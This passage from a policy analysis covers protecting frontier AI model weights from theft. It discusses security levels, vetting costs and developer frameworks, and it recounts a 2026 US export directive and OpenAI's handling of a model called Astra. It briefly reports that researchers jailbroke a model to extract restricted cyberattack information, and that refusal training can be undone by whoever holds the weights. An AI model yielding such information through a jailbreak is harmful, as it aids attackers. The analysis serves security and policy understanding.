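If theft is rare, even a 10% slowdown shortens the developer's lead slightly more than one theft does. But if a rival had lasting access to the network and took each new model as it appeared, the developer would have almost no lead, and even the 30% slowdown would be better than the thefts for those two years. The same may be true once a stolen model can do AI research, since one theft could then save the rival years of work.

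A slowdown doesn't undermine the misuse goal in this way. The developer loses money and time, but its weights are no less safe from terrorists. The developer still has to ask whether spending the same money on defences against pathogens or cyberattacks would save more lives.

SL5 would also restrict employees, both at work and outside it. Thiergart and colleagues propose a long background questionnaire modelled on the one for American security clearances, with repeat checks every 13 to 18 months. People with more access would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those with the most would have to accept limits on the jobs they could take afterwards. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Privacy laws in California and Illinois might limit how closely a company could monitor its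 staff, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign employees.

Engineers would have to work in windowless rooms without wireless devices. Companies could build such rooms in San Francisco and connect them to a distant data centre, if the links proved safe. If not, companies might have to ask researchers to move to the data centre, and Thiergart doubts leading engineers would agree to live in the desert.

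It is also unclear whether a company could sell access to a model under SL5. The draft describes a network for training and internal use, with no outside connections. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could continue to run models at all under SL5. The draft predicts that frontier models will become more valuable for internal research than for serving customers. A company might therefore accept losing sales of its newest model, though one that depended on those sales to pay for training might not.

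A company can't avoid this problem by selling only a restricted version of a model if that version has the same weights as a less restricted one. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally and offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters around it. A thief who copied the weights from a machine serving Fable 5 would therefore get Mythos 5.

SL5 would also make companies more dependent on government. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest that private companies could feasibly use, but say it may not be enough without government help. A government can, for example, check job applicants against secret intelligence. It could also pay for security that no company can justify commercially, as *AI Security Priorities* recommends. Some of that paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and they disclose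 that the recommendations could expand its market, though independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. Companies that accept government help may have to give officials more say over whom they hire and how they use their models.

### Whether partial progress is worth paying for

A developer that can't reach SL5 can still make theft harder. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers. It would also give the United States the option to stop the most capable states if that became strategically important. The country could therefore benefit even if the programme never reached SL5.

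Suppose better security raises the price of the cheapest successful theft from $500,000 to $5 million. A criminal group with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million can no longer afford it, but a state with the OC5 budget of $1 billion could afford it 200 times over. The improvement has stopped most of the likely direct thieves, which serves the misuse goal, but for the denial goal it may only have made the theft take the state longer.

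A developer can make theft more expensive only by raising the cost of the cheapest method. If a thief can bribe an employee for $500,000, theft still costs $500,000 after the developer raises the cost of a network attack from $5 million to $50 million. Anthropic similarly describes security as a matter of the weakest link, which is a good reason for it to have put many ordinary improvements ahead of its isolated network.

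When a model's secrecy matters only briefly, delaying a state's theft can be enough to defeat it. But a state that gets in too late to benefit from stealing one model can use the same access to steal the next. The developer gets the full benefit of delay only if it also finds the intruder, so under the denial goal, better detection may be worth more than another barrier.

AI may make partial progress toward the misuse goal less valuable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that investigators can no longer reliably tell from an attack's sophistication who is behind it. It also says that a suspected state-backed group used a method of running autonomous attacks in 2025 that later spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. If AI makes the $5 million theft ten times cheaper, criminals can afford it again. A developer that wants to keep them out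 has to keep improving its security as attackers' tools improve, even if it never tries to stop a great power.

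## How developers and governments handle models that raise both concerns

One set of weights may help a novice with chemistry, find software flaws and speed up AI research. A thief who steals the weights for any one of these abilities gets all of them, so the developer of such a model can't easily treat the two security goals separately.

### Why the strictest requirement governs

Google recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability. A model with several of these capabilities has to meet every minimum, so its weights need the highest of those levels. The requirement also covers every copy of the weights, including backups, versions saved during training, and copies on the machines that serve customers.

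When a model raises both concerns, one security goal may determine how strong the protection has to be, while the other determines how long it has to last.

| Ability | Protection needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | SL4 | 6 months |
| Cyberattack | SL3 | 7 months |
| Helping novices with known weapons | SL3 | 24 months |

The developer needs SL4 for the first six months and SL3 for the following eighteen. If it considered only a rival state's progress in AI, it would stop guarding the weights after six months, when terrorists could still use them. Planning only for terrorists would lead it to start at SL3, which is too little protection against a rival state.

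The highest single requirement may still be too low, because one theft can cause several kinds of harm. Suppose each of the three abilities would do 40 units of damage in a thief's hands, and better security would cut the chance of theft by five percentage points at a cost of 4 units. The improvement would prevent an expected 2 units of damage per ability, which doesn't justify the cost for any one of them, but the total of 6 units does.

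### The available rules

A developer that can't easily meet the strictest requirement has other options.

| Rule | Effect on the misuse goal | Effect on the denial goal |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against the strongest relevant attacker | Serves it | Serves it, unless the security slows research too much |
| Protect as far as feasible and disclose the gap | Serves it if the gap concerns only states that would guard their copy | Leaves the weights open to the best intelligence services |
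| Delay training | Serves it for as long as no one else builds such a model | Serves it only if rivals wait too |
| Delay release | Prevents misuse through the service, but not theft | Prevents distillation, but not theft |
| Remove a dangerous ability | Serves it for that ability | Does little, because the rest of the model is still valuable |
| Store the weights in fewer places | Serves it | Serves it |
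| Limit who may use the model | Prevents some misuse through the service, but not theft | Hinders distillation, but not theft |

Anthropic's policy comes close to the second rule, because the company promises less than it recommends to the industry. Governments can see the difference and decide whether to help or to impose restrictions. A foreign intelligence service probably learns little from the disclosure, as long as the developer doesn't list the controls it lacks.

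Delaying the release of a finished model can make theft more likely. The weights already exist, so a six-month delay means the developer must guard them for six more months. At a rate of one successful theft every five years, that adds about a 10% chance of theft. The delay is worthwhile if the developer uses it to improve its security or to let defenders repair their systems. Delaying training avoids this risk because there are no weights to steal, but a rival that keeps working will catch up.

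Removing an ability from a model suits the misuse goal best. A developer can leave material about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, and most customers won't miss it. AI research ability is much harder to remove because it consists largely of programming, mathematics and planning, which customers pay for. Cyber skills raise a similar problem, since a model has to recognise a software flaw to repair it. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the ability in place, and a thief who has the weights can undo the training.

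Limits on users do little against theft because a thief doesn't need an account. They may help indirectly if a smaller service needs fewer machines with copies of the weights. But they also make theft more attractive to anyone who has lost access.

### One invented model under two companies' rules

A model might give novices substantial help in making a known nerve agent, be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and speed up AI research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic would start from similar concerns about such a model but recommend different protection, depending on how much it speeds up research.

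| Pace of AI progress | Google, for the field | Anthropic, for the industry | Anthropic, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the earlier pace | Level 3, if Google considers this substantial | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Twice the earlier pace | Level 3 | Roughly SL4 | ASL-3 protections or better, with internal logging and security research |
| Research fully automated | Level 4 | Roughly SL4 | The same as in the row above |

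When progress is 1.5 times as fast as before, Google recommends more protection than Anthropic. Under Google's rules, the nerve agent help and the cyber skills each require only level 2+, but the research ability requires level 3 for the whole file. Anthropic's research threshold doesn't apply until the pace of progress doubles, so its industry-wide recommendation depends only on the nerve agent help. Once the pace doubles, Anthropic recommends more protection than Google, roughly SL4 compared with level 3. With full automation, the two companies recommend roughly the same protection.

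Google says its level 3 may add measures that stop any one person from getting access alone and make it harder to move data out. Level 4 may also isolate the weights and strengthen data centre security.

If the model could also help a strong team design a new pathogen, Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4 whatever the pace of research, but Google's recommendation wouldn't change.

The model's cyber skills don't raise the required security level in any row, although a hostile state would probably use them first. A developer following either set of rules could therefore have too little protection against state weaponization, unless the model's research ability happened to require more.

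How a developer handles such a model can also depend on its competitors. If other developers already had similar models with weaker security, Google could accept security below its recommended level, and Anthropic's commitment to delay development wouldn't apply.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government's most forceful intervention over a particular model began with a warning about cyberattacks. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks.

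On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

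Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

People involved gave different reasons for the order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he named a legal category of risk but gave no evidence for it.

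David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration acted after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Unnamed sources in a Semafor report, which Nolan summarises, said the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

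More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the supposed military intelligence risk and whether other models had the same capability, but none of their questions was about the theft of weights.

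The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. He also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted all the controls. Anthropic restored general access to it the next day.

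By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of jailbreaks, joint research and work on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

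Lutnick kept the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

### What the directive did for weight security

The military intelligence justification fits state weaponization better than either of the two main goals. The jailbreak also mattered for the misuse goal because criminals could have used it. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security. That seems closer to the denial goal, but the order was a poor way to pursue it. Although it would have made distillation harder, it also took away an American developer's customers.

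The order did almost nothing to protect the weights. Anthropic faced penalties for giving foreigners access, but a licensing rule doesn't stop a thief from breaking in. Anthropic's account of the settlement describes better filters and more testing, and doesn't mention any change in how the company stores or guards its weights. The shared security standard might eventually cover theft, but Anthropic hadn't said it would.

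The first stage of the restoration also makes little sense as a way to protect the weights. For four days, the government allowed selected foreigners to use Mythos 5 but not the more restricted Fable 5, which has the same weights. The policy makes sense only as a limit on who could use the models, if officials trusted the people on the Mythos list and worried about Fable's much larger group of users.

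For two weeks, the order stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models without a licence, which may have denied access to a few potential insider thieves. It may also have kept foreign engineers away from systems they normally helped to secure. Nationality is a crude guide to who might steal a model, since American employees can take bribes too.

It is also doubtful that the order kept much capability from foreign intelligence services. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, a foreign spy could have downloaded a model that could do what Amazon had shown. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, though, and its tests don't rule out a more serious jailbreak. Even so, the order would have been more useful against a jailbreak than against theft.

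Export law was also poorly suited to this purpose. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the weights of American frontier models stay in the United States while people around the world use the models through cloud services. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

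The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights under export control, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Enforcing it would have limited where companies could lawfully send weights, and so perhaps how many sites they had to guard, but it wouldn't have made any of those sites more secure.

The order may also have worked against the denial goal. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allied countries now know they can lose access to American models within days. They recommend that these countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, a government that cuts off its allies to keep a model from China could push them toward Chinese models.

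### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar problem in August 2026, but found it through its own tests. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

OpenAI was already tightening security while it developed Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, limits on network and tool access, more monitoring, and "enhanced protection and encryption of model weights". The protection of weights directly addresses theft, which nothing in the June settlement between Anthropic and the government does.

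How much the encryption helps depends on where OpenAI uses it. A thief who steals encrypted weights from a disk can't use them without the key. But a chip normally needs decrypted weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls the machine may still be able to copy them. The special chips that the SL5 draft calls for would help, if they become available.

OpenAI stopped work that didn't meet its new requirements, without waiting for a final rating. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that some of Astra's training and tests met them, while a "significant number" of other workloads had to wait. This is a good way to apply the strictest-requirement rule, because it protects a model while the developer is still building it.

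On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It said the purpose was to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment. These concern what a model might do by itself, so theft by outsiders was probably not the main reason for the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though it said the incident had made the work more urgent.

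OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and gave Astra its final Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, only 27 days after the first warning, and called Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model.

OpenAI relied mainly on limits on what users could do with the public version. It restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, such limits don't restrict someone who steals the weights if the restricted and public versions use the same ones. A broad release also usually requires putting copies of the weights on more machines.

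OpenAI did more for weight security in handling Astra than the Commerce Department did in handling Fable and Mythos. But it didn't name the class of attacker its new controls were meant to stop, so outsiders can't tell which of the two security goals they serve. The company probably didn't achieve protection against state attackers in 27 days, since the SL5 Task Force allows six months just for switching such protection on. It later disconnected its training clusters from the internet, which probably helped more, though the machines that serve customers stayed connected.

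### What the law requires

Neither the June directive nor OpenAI's framework set a lasting legal standard for protecting weights. Several laws mention weight security, but they name different attackers or none.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

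The first two groups roughly match RAND's OC3. The last phrase covers a rival state if the developer expects one to attack, and the developer must take its models' current and expected capabilities into account. A company whose model automates AI research would find it hard to argue that no state would want it. But the Code doesn't require the company to be able to stop a state's best operation. It also exempts models less capable than one that anybody can download, which fits the misuse goal's protection period.

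California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The requirement covers everyone from a dishonest employee to a foreign intelligence service, but it sets no level of protection against any of them, so a company could comply with a framework that describes SL2 measures.

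New York's legislature used stronger language in the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. It required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access or misuse that could lead to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors", which could include states as well as the most capable criminal groups. The state later amended the act to bring it much closer to California's law.

Federal proposals give more attention to theft by foreign states. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft. It defines the attackers as "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft". These are the thieves who matter most under the denial goal, but companies would not have to follow the guide. The annual defence act for 2026 tells the Pentagon to write security requirements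 for the AI it buys, which would bind only companies that want its contracts.

| Text | Attackers named or implied | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and others the developer expects | A stated security goal and measures to meet it |
| California's SB 53 | Any internal or external party | A published description that the developer must follow |
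| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | Sophisticated actors who could cause critical harm | A description of reasonable protections |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | States and other highly resourced thieves | Government guidance |
| Defence act for 2026 | Threats to AI that the Pentagon buys | Security requirements for contractors |

The rules for reporting a theft also differ. Companies that sign the European Code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. California law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy an American model and use it to catch up in AI without triggering that part of the law.

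California's approach may also discourage ambitious promises. A developer that promises SL4 in its published framework and fails to provide it risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it can avoid that risk by promising less and recommending SL4 to the rest of the industry. Anthropic gave other reasons for moving its highest security levels from promises to recommendations, but the law now gives every large developer a reason to do the same.
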